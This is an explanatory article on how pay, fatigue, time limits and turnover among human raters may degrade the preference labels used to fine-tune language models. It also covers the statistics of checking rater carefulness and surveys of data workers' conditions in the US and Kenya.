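# How rater pay, fatigue and turnover affect the quality of human preference labels used to fine-tune AI models

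## How are human preference labels made, and by whom?

A human preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use these labels to adjust a model after its initial training on web text. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use the labels to train a second model to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The raters who supply the judgements are also called annotators, labellers, crowdworkers or data workers. They do it for money, often for many hours, and usually for a firm other than the one that builds the model. Since most pairs have no correct answer to check against, the quality of a label depends on the rater's attention and judgement, which pay, fatigue and turnover may affect.

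### From a pair of answers to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025, last revised September 2026), gives two example answers to a user who writes, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." One answer bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that the situation is stressful, suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across, and tells the user to rest. Suppose a rater reads the prompt and both answers, with the developer's guidelines in mind, and picks the warmer one. The training data then includes the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the rater's reasons or when in the shift the rater chose.

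The rating task varies by developer. Raters for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, graded each answer from 1 to 7, marked any faults from a list, and then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one inattentive ranking can add up to 36 labels to the data. In Anthropic's 2022 study, raters held a conversation with the model and chose between two replies at each turn (Bai et al., 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They therefore wrote the prompts as well as judging the answers, and a conversation typically yielded about four comparisons.

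*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compares two ways of collecting preferences, using 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published data. Each of 33 graduate students graded answers singly and, at another time, chose between the same answers in pairs. Two students made the same choice on 59% of pairs, and on 54% when their choices were derived from their grades. After correction for chance, agreement was about the same in both formats, although developers tend to assume that choosing is easier than grading and so more reliable. A student's own grades and choices favoured the same answer on only 60% of pairs. These were students on a course, not paid raters, but the result suggests that a label depends a good deal on how the developer puts the question, even before pay or fatigue has any effect.

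With enough labels, the developer trains the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The link between scores and labels is usually the Bradley-Terry model. It is an assumption: the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, and rises with that difference along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. In symbols, for a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂),

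P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of one point gives 73%, and a difference of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so as to make the quantity −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) as small as possible on average over all the labelled pairs.

Suppose the reward model already scores a warm answer one point above a blunt one. Another label for the warm answer widens the gap by an amount proportional to 0.27, the probability the model had given to the blunt answer being preferred. A label for the blunt answer, perhaps from a rater who clicked without reading, narrows the gap by an amount proportional to 0.73, so the unexpected label changes the scores more. Errors without a consistent direction still tend to cancel as labels accumulate, but errors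 that favour one kind of answer do not. Because the training formula has no term for the rater, any consistent habit of the workforce ends up in the scores as if it were a quality of the answers.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The developer maximises

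average score − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those in its training data. If the label on the example pair was typical, the next nervous speaker gets a gentler reply. No rater need have seen that speaker's prompt: Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts to train their reward model, and a separate set of about 31,000, with no human labels at all, for the reinforcement learning. The judgements of a small workforce in this way reach a much larger body of text.

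Some developers train the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without fitting a separate reward model. The training raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is possible because the best model under the penalised objective already implies a score for every answer. That score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under that model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for both answers in a pair and so cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The method still needs the same labels from raters.

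### From laboratory to rater

AI laboratories usually obtain labels from raters through at least one other company. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational corporations, which found that almost 500 companies work in AI data collection and labelling, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of them. The count covers all kinds of data work, including preference labelling. Some of these intermediaries pass contracts on to subsidiaries in India or the Philippines. Amazon also lets customers of its cloud service hire workers through vendors it recommends, so a company may buy labels while knowing little about who made them.

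Some raters are employees of outsourcing firms. Sama, which is based in San Francisco and has offices in Nairobi, employed people to work on Meta's AI systems. According to Arends, these workers used Meta's software, and Meta tracked their productivity while Sama recorded their attendance. In April 2026 Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies after Meta gave notice that it was ending the engagement. The workers did general data work, including work on Meta's camera glasses, so the episode is not direct evidence about preference labels. It does show that a client can disperse a trained workforce it does not employ.

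Other raters work as independent contractors through online platforms. Outlier, a platform owned by the data-labelling company Scale AI, pays its contractors by the task. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs, supplied most of the raters for Anthropic's 2022 work.

For harder material, developers look for raters with particular education or skills. Nakano and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, needed people who could research a question on the web and compare long answers with sources. They hired 10 freelancers through the marketplace Upwork and 46 through the vendor Surge AI, most with a university degree, and paid them by the hour after a paid trial of a few hours. The researchers also did around 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater to monitor agreement.

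In any of these arrangements, a few raters may produce most of the labels. In the *WebGPT* project, the five busiest contractors supplied around half of the data. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found early on that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of their data. With so few people doing most of the labeling, a month of poor work by one of them, or that person's departure, could noticeably affect the dataset.

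### What developers disclose

The fullest accounts of hiring are now several years old. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked sample answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. They looked for about 75% agreement on each test, though this was not a strict cutoff. They also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts and asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Nineteen raters answered a voluntary survey, in which the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%).

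The screening did not clearly make the labels more consistent. To check whether the model would suit other people, the researchers hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the test. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters. However, the test was mainly meant to find people alert to harmful content, and it may have succeeded at that.

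Bai and colleagues at Anthropic selected workers by their writing rather than by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. They expected people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model to judge its answers well too. They spot-checked the writing, kept the workers whose dialogues were the most varied and sophisticated, and banned a small number whose data was very poor. When they later compared the workers' choices with their own, average agreement was about 63%, against the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. They called this poor compared with similar projects.

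Two of their remarks are relevant to working conditions, though neither is based on an experiment. They found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where hourly pay was simple to arrange, while Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. They also say that the group of raters changed during the project, probably for the better. Weekly retraining on fresh labels improved the model, but they note that better raters might explain part of the gain.

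Developers have since published much less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. He found nothing further on how OpenAI hires or prepares raters for GPT-4 and its successors. In 2023, Meta described a multi-step assessment for people who wrote example answers for Llama 2, but it may not have applied to those who compared answers. Google said that data collection for the first Gemini followed its own best practices. With Claude 3, in 2024, Anthropic said that it used several data work platforms "responsible for engaging and managing data workers", whose tasks included selecting preferred outputs. It made a similar statement with Claude 4 in 2025. Outsiders can tell from Anthropic's statements that people were still doing the work, but not how raters were screened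 or on what terms they worked.

### How much of the work is still human

Developers now use other fine-tuning methods alongside RLHF. They rely heavily on automatic checks, which reward a model for solving a mathematics problem correctly, for example. They also have other models compare answers in place of raters, or score answers against written criteria (rubrics) for each prompt. Chalkidis reports, from Meta's and Alibaba's documents, that models now generate most of the fine-tuning data. He suggests that companies may say so little about raters partly because AI feedback has grown, and notes that the documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain how the developers used human-collected data, if they used any.

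According to Lambert, models have largely taken over the writing of example answers, but they have not replaced people to the same extent in preference labelling. Academic studies find that AI-made preference labels perform comparably to human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as "a competitive moat", and professional workforces still produce the datasets for the most popular models. Nobody outside those companies knows what percentage of the labels people make. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but Chalkidis found no count for later Llama models, or for Claude or GPT models after the first of each series.

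Humans probably supply a smaller share of the feedback than they once did, but their labels are still used where automatic checks don't work. For example, no test can settle which reply is better for someone dreading a presentation. Lambert describes preference training as largely concerned with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A change in the rater would be hardest to notice in these judgements.

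### How conditions could reach the label

Lambert lists as open questions how the context of the workplace informs the data and whether repetitive labelling shifts a rater's own preferences. Working conditions might affect labels in three ways. First, raters may put less effort into each label. Someone paid by the task, for example, may read only the opening lines of both answers and pick the one that looks more thorough. Second, hours of distressing or monotonous material may change a rater's state of mind, so that they judge the same two answers differently even though they are trying as hard as before. Third, the group of raters may change, if experienced raters leave and their replacements have a different idea of what a helpful answer is.

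If a vendor cuts raters' pay and the labels get worse, the same raters may have become careless, or the careful ones may have left for other work. The labels alone may not show which has happened, and a remedy for one problem would do little for the other.

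## How can the quality of a preference label be measured when there is no right answer?

Suppose three in four people would choose the warm answer to the nervous speaker, and a rater chooses the blunt one. The rater may have clicked without reading or may prefer the blunt answer, and the label looks the same either way. A supervisor can see that a photograph of a cat has been wrongly labeled as a dog, but rereading the two answers only produces a second opinion. Developers therefore tend to assess a rater over many labels instead of judging a single label, and they have four main ways of doing so.

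### Four checks on a rater

The most common check is inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same label to the same pair. A team can calculate it without knowing any right answers, as long as several people label the same material. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) write in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotation teams often rely on agreement as their main sign of quality. They object that it is evidence of reliability (repeating the measurement gives the same result) but not of validity (the measurement captures what it is meant to capture). If every rater takes "helpful" to mean "long", agreement will be high and the labels will be wrong. Harvey and colleagues also write that agreement is not necessarily meaningful for preference tasks, where people may differ for good reasons.

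Agreement between raters may even rise when working conditions get worse. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on many kinds of annotation, argues that workers in insecure jobs put compliance with the client ahead of their honest judgement, because a dissenting answer may cost them money. If that happens in preference labelling, raters who are worried about their pay could agree closely because they all choose what they think the developer wants.

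Self-consistency is how often a rater gives the same label when shown the same pair again. Differences in taste between raters don't affect it, since someone who prefers blunt advice should prefer it again next week. But any stable habit also produces consistent labels. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either will match their earlier labels perfectly, and so will one who remembers their first choices.

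A third check is agreement with an expert, such as a researcher, a manager or a senior rater. The expert labels a sample of the rater's pairs and counts how often their labels match. This compares the rater's labels with the developer's own standard, which other raters may not share. But experts also have tastes, so a low score may mean that the rater is careless or that the two people like different answers.

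Gold questions are pairs of replies where one is almost certainly better, such as a correct reply and gibberish, and the developer mixes them into the work. A rater who gets one wrong has probably not read it. But gold questions work only because their answers are obvious, so they test raters where developers least need human judgement. A rater can pass them at a glance and still guess on every close pair.

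### What carelessness does to the numbers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, offer a simple model that makes these checks comparable. A rater judges each pair with care with probability η, the commitment level, and otherwise picks at random. If a share p of people would prefer answer A, a careful label favours A with probability p and a careless one with probability ½. Overall,

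P(label favours A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(p − ½).

Carelessness therefore pulls every rater's choices towards an even split. Two raters with commitment levels η₁ and η₂, judging the same pair independently, agree with probability

½ + 2η₁η₂(p − ½)².

Suppose 75% of people would choose the same answer in a pair. Two careful raters both choose the majority answer with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25%, and both choose the other with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, so they agree 62.5% of the time. If both instead guess at random on a fifth of their pairs (η = 0.8), each chooses the majority answer 70% of the time, and they agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Agreement falls by only 4.5 percentage points, even though a fifth of each rater's labels are now random. If only one of them guesses this often, agreement falls by 2.5 points, to 60%.

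Researchers often correct agreement for chance by subtracting the 50% that raters choosing at random would reach, then rescaling the rest so that perfect agreement scores 1. On that scale, agreement falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which looks more alarming. But the correction enlarges the fall and its sampling error by the same factor, so the fall is no easier to detect.

This makes the agreement rates in the early RLHF papers hard to interpret. OpenAI's screened raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, and Anthropic's raters agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. Under the model, fully careful raters would agree 73% of the time on pairs that divide people about 84 to 16, but so would raters at η = 0.8 on clearer pairs that divide people 92 to 8. Fully careful raters would agree about 63% of the time on pairs that divide people 75 to 25. Nobody published how the wider population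 would have split on the pairs these raters compared, so the rates could reflect the raters' care or the closeness of the answers.

Self-consistency behaves differently. A careful rater may still waver on some pairs, so Liu and colleagues add a quantity δ, the share of carefully judged pairs on which the repeat is no better than a guess. A guess matches half the time, so a careful rater matches on 1 − δ/2 of pairs and a careless one on half of them. Averaging over the two gives

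P(same label twice) = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = η(1 − δ)/2 + ½.

With δ = 0.1, a fully committed rater (η = 1) matches 0.45 + 0.5 = 95% of the time, and a rater at η = 0.8 matches 0.36 + 0.5 = 86% of the time. This drop in η lowers self-consistency by nine points, whereas it changed agreement with a careful colleague by two and a half. The formula does not include the share p, so under the model self-consistency doesn't depend on how much people in general disagree about the pair.

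This result calls for caution because the formula contains two unknowns and a repeat test supplies only one number. A rate of 86% could come from a rater who guesses on a fifth of pairs, or from a fully careful rater who finds more of the pairs too close to call (δ = 0.28). Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, and set it at 0.02 in some of their simulations, but they assume this rather than measuring it in real raters.

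The formula also assumes that a rater gives a pair the same care at both showings. A tired rater's attention may vary. If it varied independently between showings, η² would replace η in the formula, and a rater with η = 0.8 would give matching labels only 79% of the time. A manager who put that 79% into the published formula would conclude that the rater had judged only 64% of the pairs carefully.

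The most doubtful assumption, I think most people who have done repetitive work would say, is that a careless rater flips a coin.

A rater in a hurry is more likely to use a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer. Suppose people split 75 to 25 on every pair, and the majority prefers the longer answer on 70% of pairs. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading will agree with a careful colleague on 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60%, of pairs. A rater who judges four fifths of the pairs properly and guesses on the rest will have the same agreement rate. The rater using the shortcut will also be 100% self-consistent. The shortcut therefore creates a systematic bias that more labels do not remove and that neither agreement nor self-consistency checks detect.

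### How many labels a check needs

Checking a rater's labels against an expert's also reveals little about the rater's commitment when the two answers are close. In Liu and colleagues' model, the labels match with probability ½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½), where η is the rater's commitment, p is the probability that a committed rater would choose answer A, and q is the probability that the expert would. When p or q is near ½, the second term almost vanishes, so the rater's commitment barely affects how often the labels match.

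They therefore ask how well any test could do, even one that used the true value of p for every pair. A test can make two mistakes: it can fail a careful rater or pass a slack one. They prove that the chances of these two errors, added together, cannot be less than

½ × exp(−nD),

where n is the number of labels inspected and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the labels of a slack rater and those of a careful one. On pairs that all divide people 75 to 25, with η = 0.8 for the slack rater and 1 for the careful one, D is only about 0.0064. Bringing the combined error down to 10% would then take at least 250 inspected labels.

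Real datasets contain both close and clear pairs. Liu and colleagues estimated p, the share of people who would prefer a given answer, for four public preference datasets, partly by using trained preference models as stand-ins for the population. On three of them (PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra), reaching a reasonably low error took between 100 and 500 inspected labels per rater. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. These are best-case figures, since no human expert knows p. Checking a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week would mean inspecting several hundred of them every week. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

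The table shows results for four checks under the same model, for pairs on which people split 75 to 25. The last column shows roughly how many checks are needed to tell the two raters apart with a 5% chance of each kind of error.

| Check | Match rate at η = 1 | Match rate at η = 0.8 | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert whose tastes vary as the population's do | 62.5% | 60% | 4,100 |
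| Expert who always picks the majority answer | 75% | 70% | 860 |
| Repeat of the same pair, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 110 |
| Gold question with a certain answer | 100% | 90% | 29 |

When each rater has about 100 shared comparisons, as in the WebGPT project, chance alone moves an agreement rate by about five percentage points in either direction. That is twice the effect of one rater slackening to η = 0.8. A test of this size can therefore detect a rater who guesses most of the time, but not one who has begun to skim.

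Gold questions perform best in the table because a rater in the model has the same commitment level on every pair. Real raters can spot an easy pair and answer it correctly with almost no effort, so 29 correct answers may be little evidence of how well they label close pairs. Repeats avoid this problem if the developer draws them at random from the ordinary work. Each repeat also requires only one extra label and none of an expert's time.

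Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater can't easily remember the first answer. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 a label. Repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget and gives 100 repeats per rater, close to the number in the table.

They also suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency reliably, but that seems too few to detect anything but gross carelessness. Over 20 repeats, the careful rater in the table would match their earlier answer 19 times on average, and the slack one about 17 times. A rule that failed everyone with 17 matches or fewer would catch only about 55% of the slack raters and wrongly fail 7% or 8% of the careful ones.

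### What happened when people judged the same pair twice

Published repeat tests of preference choices are scarce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbot users like answers that draw on stored personal information, includes a small one. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared an answer that used their personal details with one that did not. They could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

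The raters preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. They repeated their choice in 73.9% of comparisons (34 of 46) where they had first rated the answer "much better", but in only 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had rated it "slightly better". Because of this gap, the researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences.

The 68% result cannot go straight into the self-consistency formula because the scale included a tie, and a preference that became a tie on the second day counted as a mismatch. Someone picking among the five options at random would land on the same side 40% of the time, while the formula uses 50%. If 68% is entered anyway, it fits both a rater who judges 40% of pairs with care when δ = 0.1 and a fully careful rater with δ = 0.64.

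The second reading is easier to believe. These people were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. The task took about half an hour and paid $14 an hour, so long shifts and very low pay are unlikely explanations. The drop from strong to slight preferences also suggests that people waver more on close pairs, which would mean that δ depends on the pair. With so few comparisons, however, the 15-point gap could be chance, and the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

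If careful people change their answers this often, repeated questions lose some of their advantage over comparison with an expert. Liu and colleagues show that self-consistency is the more informative check when 1 − δ is larger than the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), the term that governs the expert's match rate. With δ = 0.64, the left side is 0.36. Self-consistency is then more informative than comparison with an expert of ordinary tastes on 75-to-25 pairs, where the right side is 0.25, but less informative than comparison with an expert who always finds the majority answer, where the right side is 0.5. The case for repeats thus depends on δ, which can be estimated only roughly from ten people who came back to label again.

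### Inconsistent raters in PRISM and PluriHarms

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels may not record a preference at all. They analysed two public datasets in which people gave scores instead of choosing between answers. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers by how much they liked them. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful they were. Filtering out the less consistent PluriHarms raters flipped the majority verdict between harmful and not harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average.

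This is strong evidence that careless raters change what a developer learns from the data only if inconsistency means carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how widely each rater's scores varied across the different prompts in a theme. They divided this by the variation expected from a random selection of the same rater's scores. The filter counted a high ratio as inconsistency and did not use repeated questions.

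Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. In one PluriHarms prompt, the writer asks which household items people misuse for self-injury and explains that they want to avoid the risks. In another, the writer asks much the same question without the explanation. A rater who scores the two prompts differently may be paying closer attention than one who gives every mention of self-injury the same score, but scoring them differently raises that rater's ratio.

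In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. Restricting the pool to either half therefore changed some verdicts, as expected when a prompt's scores are close to 50 and the raters change.

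They argue that the 13-point difference can't be ordinary noise, because the less consistent raters leaned in one direction, towards leniency. But random answering could produce the same lean, because guesses on a scale from 0 to 100 average about 50. A guesser will therefore look lenient on a prompt that careful raters score at 80. Guessing would not explain the lean if it also appeared on prompts that careful raters score well below 50.

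Their comparisons of individual items are closer to a repeat test. In PRISM they looked for cases where one rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on nearly identical prompts, and found 136 among 683 candidate pairs. The chatbot's answers were also identical in only 65 of the 136, so in the rest the rater may have been scoring a better or worse answer. In 44 of those 65, the answers also came from the same chatbot. In one of these 44 cases, a rater gave the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

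Ghafouri and colleagues judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers people give when they have no opinion. This is a plausible explanation for the greeting, which has hardly anything in it to like or dislike, but boredom would explain it too. They reply that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, though passing a check shows attention only at that moment. They also selected the 44 cases for their large differences, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often people repeat a score.

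PluriHarms compared seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of them to be equivalent in meaning. When raters scored both prompts in one of these three pairs, their two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. The rate was 24% for two technical requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. The same raters were much more consistent on one pair than on the other, which suggests that a good part of the inconsistency comes from the question.

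A statistical model in the same paper supports that reading. Differences between harm themes explained over four times as much of the variance in the inconsistency ratio as lasting differences between raters. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained very little of it. The listed predictors did not include pay, hours worked or time since a break, so the analysis does not show whether working conditions affect consistency.

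A test of those conditions would have to hold the questions fixed. Raters could label a set of pairs while fresh, then relabel a random half while fresh and the other half at the end of a long shift. Close pairs would lower both match rates about equally, so any gap between the rates would be due to the shift. If tiredness cut the match rate from 95% to 86%, a study would need about 160 repeats in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

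## Under what conditions do raters work?

Pay and employment arrangements vary widely among people who judge AI answers for a living. Part-time employees of US outsourcing firms may earn about $15 an hour, specialist contractors can earn several times as much, and many workers in poorer countries earn a dollar or two an hour. SOMO, a Dutch research centre, classes Telus Digital and Sama as outsourcing firms, and Mercor and Scale AI as online platforms. Because developers disclose so little about their raters, much of the public evidence comes from two surveys of workers and from interviews with them.

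### Two surveys of data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* has the most detailed figures. It was published by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), whose members include contractors on Google projects, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the US and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their jobs ranged from moderating content to evaluating chatbot answers, and the results do not separate preference labelling from the rest. Some of the work is similar to preference labelling, though. For example, one Telus employee compares two sets of Google search results and says which serves the user better.

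The two groups tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. In the invitation, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, TechEquity and AWU-CWA told readers that the results would help worker organisations "to build worker power". Workers with a grievance had more reason than contented ones to spend ten minutes on the survey. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) said when it announced the results that poor conditions were widespread in US data work, but a sample gathered this way cannot show how widespread they are.

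Missing responses may have made the results look better than the truth. Only people who had done the work in the previous six months could take part, which excluded those who had quit earlier. Others may have been afraid to answer. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a complaint over the treatment of AI raters at GlobalLogic, where a team leader said the firm had introduced a policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay.

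The figures for Kenya come from Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. In December 2025, the researchers sent ten questions through a messaging channel run by a local data workers' collective, and 134 people replied without payment. Workers outside the channel could not take part. Among the respondents, 120 labelled data and 67 moderated content, and many did more than one kind of work. Only 33 checked user preferences, for example in chatbots. This is the category closest to preference labelling, but there are no separate results for these workers. None of the questions covered time limits, training or label quality.

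### Pay for general and specialist work

Respondents to the US survey earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Part-time employees, the largest group, earned a median of $14.60 an hour, compared with $21.00 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors.

Those rates don't include time spent waiting for tasks. Two thirds of respondents waited at least three hours a week, and a quarter waited more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who earned $15 an hour for 29 hours and waited another eight hours unpaid would make about $11.75 an hour overall. Just over half also said they were not paid for the tests they took to qualify for work.

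In the Kenyan survey, 104 of the 134 respondents earned less than $300 a month before tax, and only one earned more than $500. Wilson and colleagues give the national average as $540. Median pay was in the $200 to $300 a month band, and median hours were in the 40 to 60 a week band. A person in both bands would earn between about $0.77 and $1.73 an hour. This fits TIME magazine's earlier finding, recounted in the UCLA Anderson Review, that Kenyans at Sama typically earned less than $2 an hour for filtering offensive text for ChatGPT. That work was closer to content moderation than to comparing answers.

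Hourly earnings are harder to work out where companies pay by the task. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (Dawn, 2025) reports that a Venezuelan woman in Colombia told the news agency AFP she worked for five labelling platforms and earned 5 to 25 US cents a task. In August 2026, The Conversation published a researcher's account of interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia. Most did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, for as little as A$6 a day.

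Specialists can earn far more. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The researcher in The Conversation puts pay at A$400 to A$800 an hour for people in richer countries with doctorates or similar qualifications, but says such tasks are rare and hard to get. Other specialist rates are lower. In 2025 AFP found that Outlier was advertising $30 to $50 an hour for biologists, Malay speakers and programmers who could work in Spanish. Vermes's *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* describes a woman in the US with a doctorate whose $55-an-hour philosophy contract through Mercor ended after two weeks.

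Most of these figures are advertised rates or one person's experience, so they do not show what specialists typically earn. Some of the work is also not preference labelling. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a school social worker in Tampa, Florida, who earns as much from 20 hours a week on Mercor as from 40 hours in her main job. She writes instructions for a model to carry out social work on fictional cases, and another team reviews the model's answers. Only an experiment could show whether paying the reviewers more would improve their judgements.

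### Hours, deadlines and monitoring

A vendor that records only a rater's hours on its own project may underestimate how much that person works. In the US survey, 55% of respondents had at least one other job. El Cronista describes a hospital doctor in San Francisco who works 50 to 60 hours a week on night shifts and about ten more for Mercor on her days off.

Many vendors set an average estimated time (AET) for each task, and 69% of the US respondents had to meet one. More than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. This is the survey's most direct evidence on label quality, but recruitment can distort this kind of answer. If one worker in three found the limits too short, and those workers were three times as likely as the others to fill in a survey about their conditions, 60% of the respondents would say the limits were too short.

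Time limits matter more when pay depends on them. A Telus worker said that a task might allow five minutes to check a video that could run for three hours, and that anyone who took ten minutes would still be paid for five. At a rate of $15 an hour, a rater who took ten minutes would effectively earn $7.50 an hour. A former Outlier worker said that on some projects, a task expired at its maximum time and the worker lost all the pay for it.

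Specialists report the same pressure. In October 2026 bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a freelance communications expert, identified as Victoria, who had worked for a leading AI laboratory through a platform. Soon after she began, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled, and other people took new tasks within seconds, so her billed hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changes to the guidelines. She left after a little over two months.

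Some platforms also monitor raters while they work. The Verge and New York Magazine followed a writer they call Katya, whose story appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). After she was invited to apply to Mercor, she received a job offer that required her to install monitoring software. According to bianet, workers sued Mercor in April 2026 after a security breach exposed screenshots of their computers and recordings of their job interviews. Monitoring might deter raters from clicking at random, and it lets vendors enforce time limits to the minute, but screen recordings cannot show whether raters have thought about what is on the screen.

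### Training, instructions and distressing material

Only 15% of the US respondents called their training highly effective, and 36% called it not effective. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that 87% regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. But that figure appears to cover everyone who did not answer "never", including the 37% who answered "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. Still, 46% got such tasks several times a week or more.

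Raters may not know what standard they have to meet, either. Only 14% said their employer had made the measures for staying in good standing completely clear. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described a 97% accuracy target and online guidance that did not cover many of the AI answers that came up. Almost a third of respondents said a vendor had suspended them, most of them without pay. That insecurity could encourage the compliance that Munir and colleagues describe.

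In Kenya, 60 of the 134 respondents saw violent, sexual or other graphic content every day, and another 25 saw it every other day. Those who saw more of it did not consistently earn more. In the US survey, 62% said their employer offered no mental-health support. Some had access to online therapy (22%) or paid time for their wellbeing (11%), but only 1% had a cap on time spent on sensitive material. Many of these people were moderators or did other data work, so the figures may not apply to raters who compare ordinary chatbot answers.

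### What raters say it does to their judgements

The Telus worker who checked videos said the five-minute limit made it hard to be accurate. The former Outlier worker asked how anyone could read an essay, grade it and write feedback in five minutes. Raters must read two answers to give a preference label, so a limit that is tight for one essay would be even tighter for a pair. Someone who runs out of time may guess or take a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer.

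Time limits may also change who labels which pairs. More than 60% of the US respondents who answered this question said they at least occasionally skipped or escalated tasks because the time was too short, and 33% said they did so every week. Skipping a task may prevent a bad label. But if careful raters tend to skip pairs with the longest answers, more of those pairs will go to raters who are willing to rush.

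Raters may have to judge material they do not understand. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that Google used to encourage raters of its Gemini model to skip an answer if they lacked critical expertise in the subject, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A layperson rating a medical answer might be able to judge the tone but not the dose. If two answers differ in both, the layperson could prefer the better-written one even though its dose is wrong, and a second layperson might well agree.

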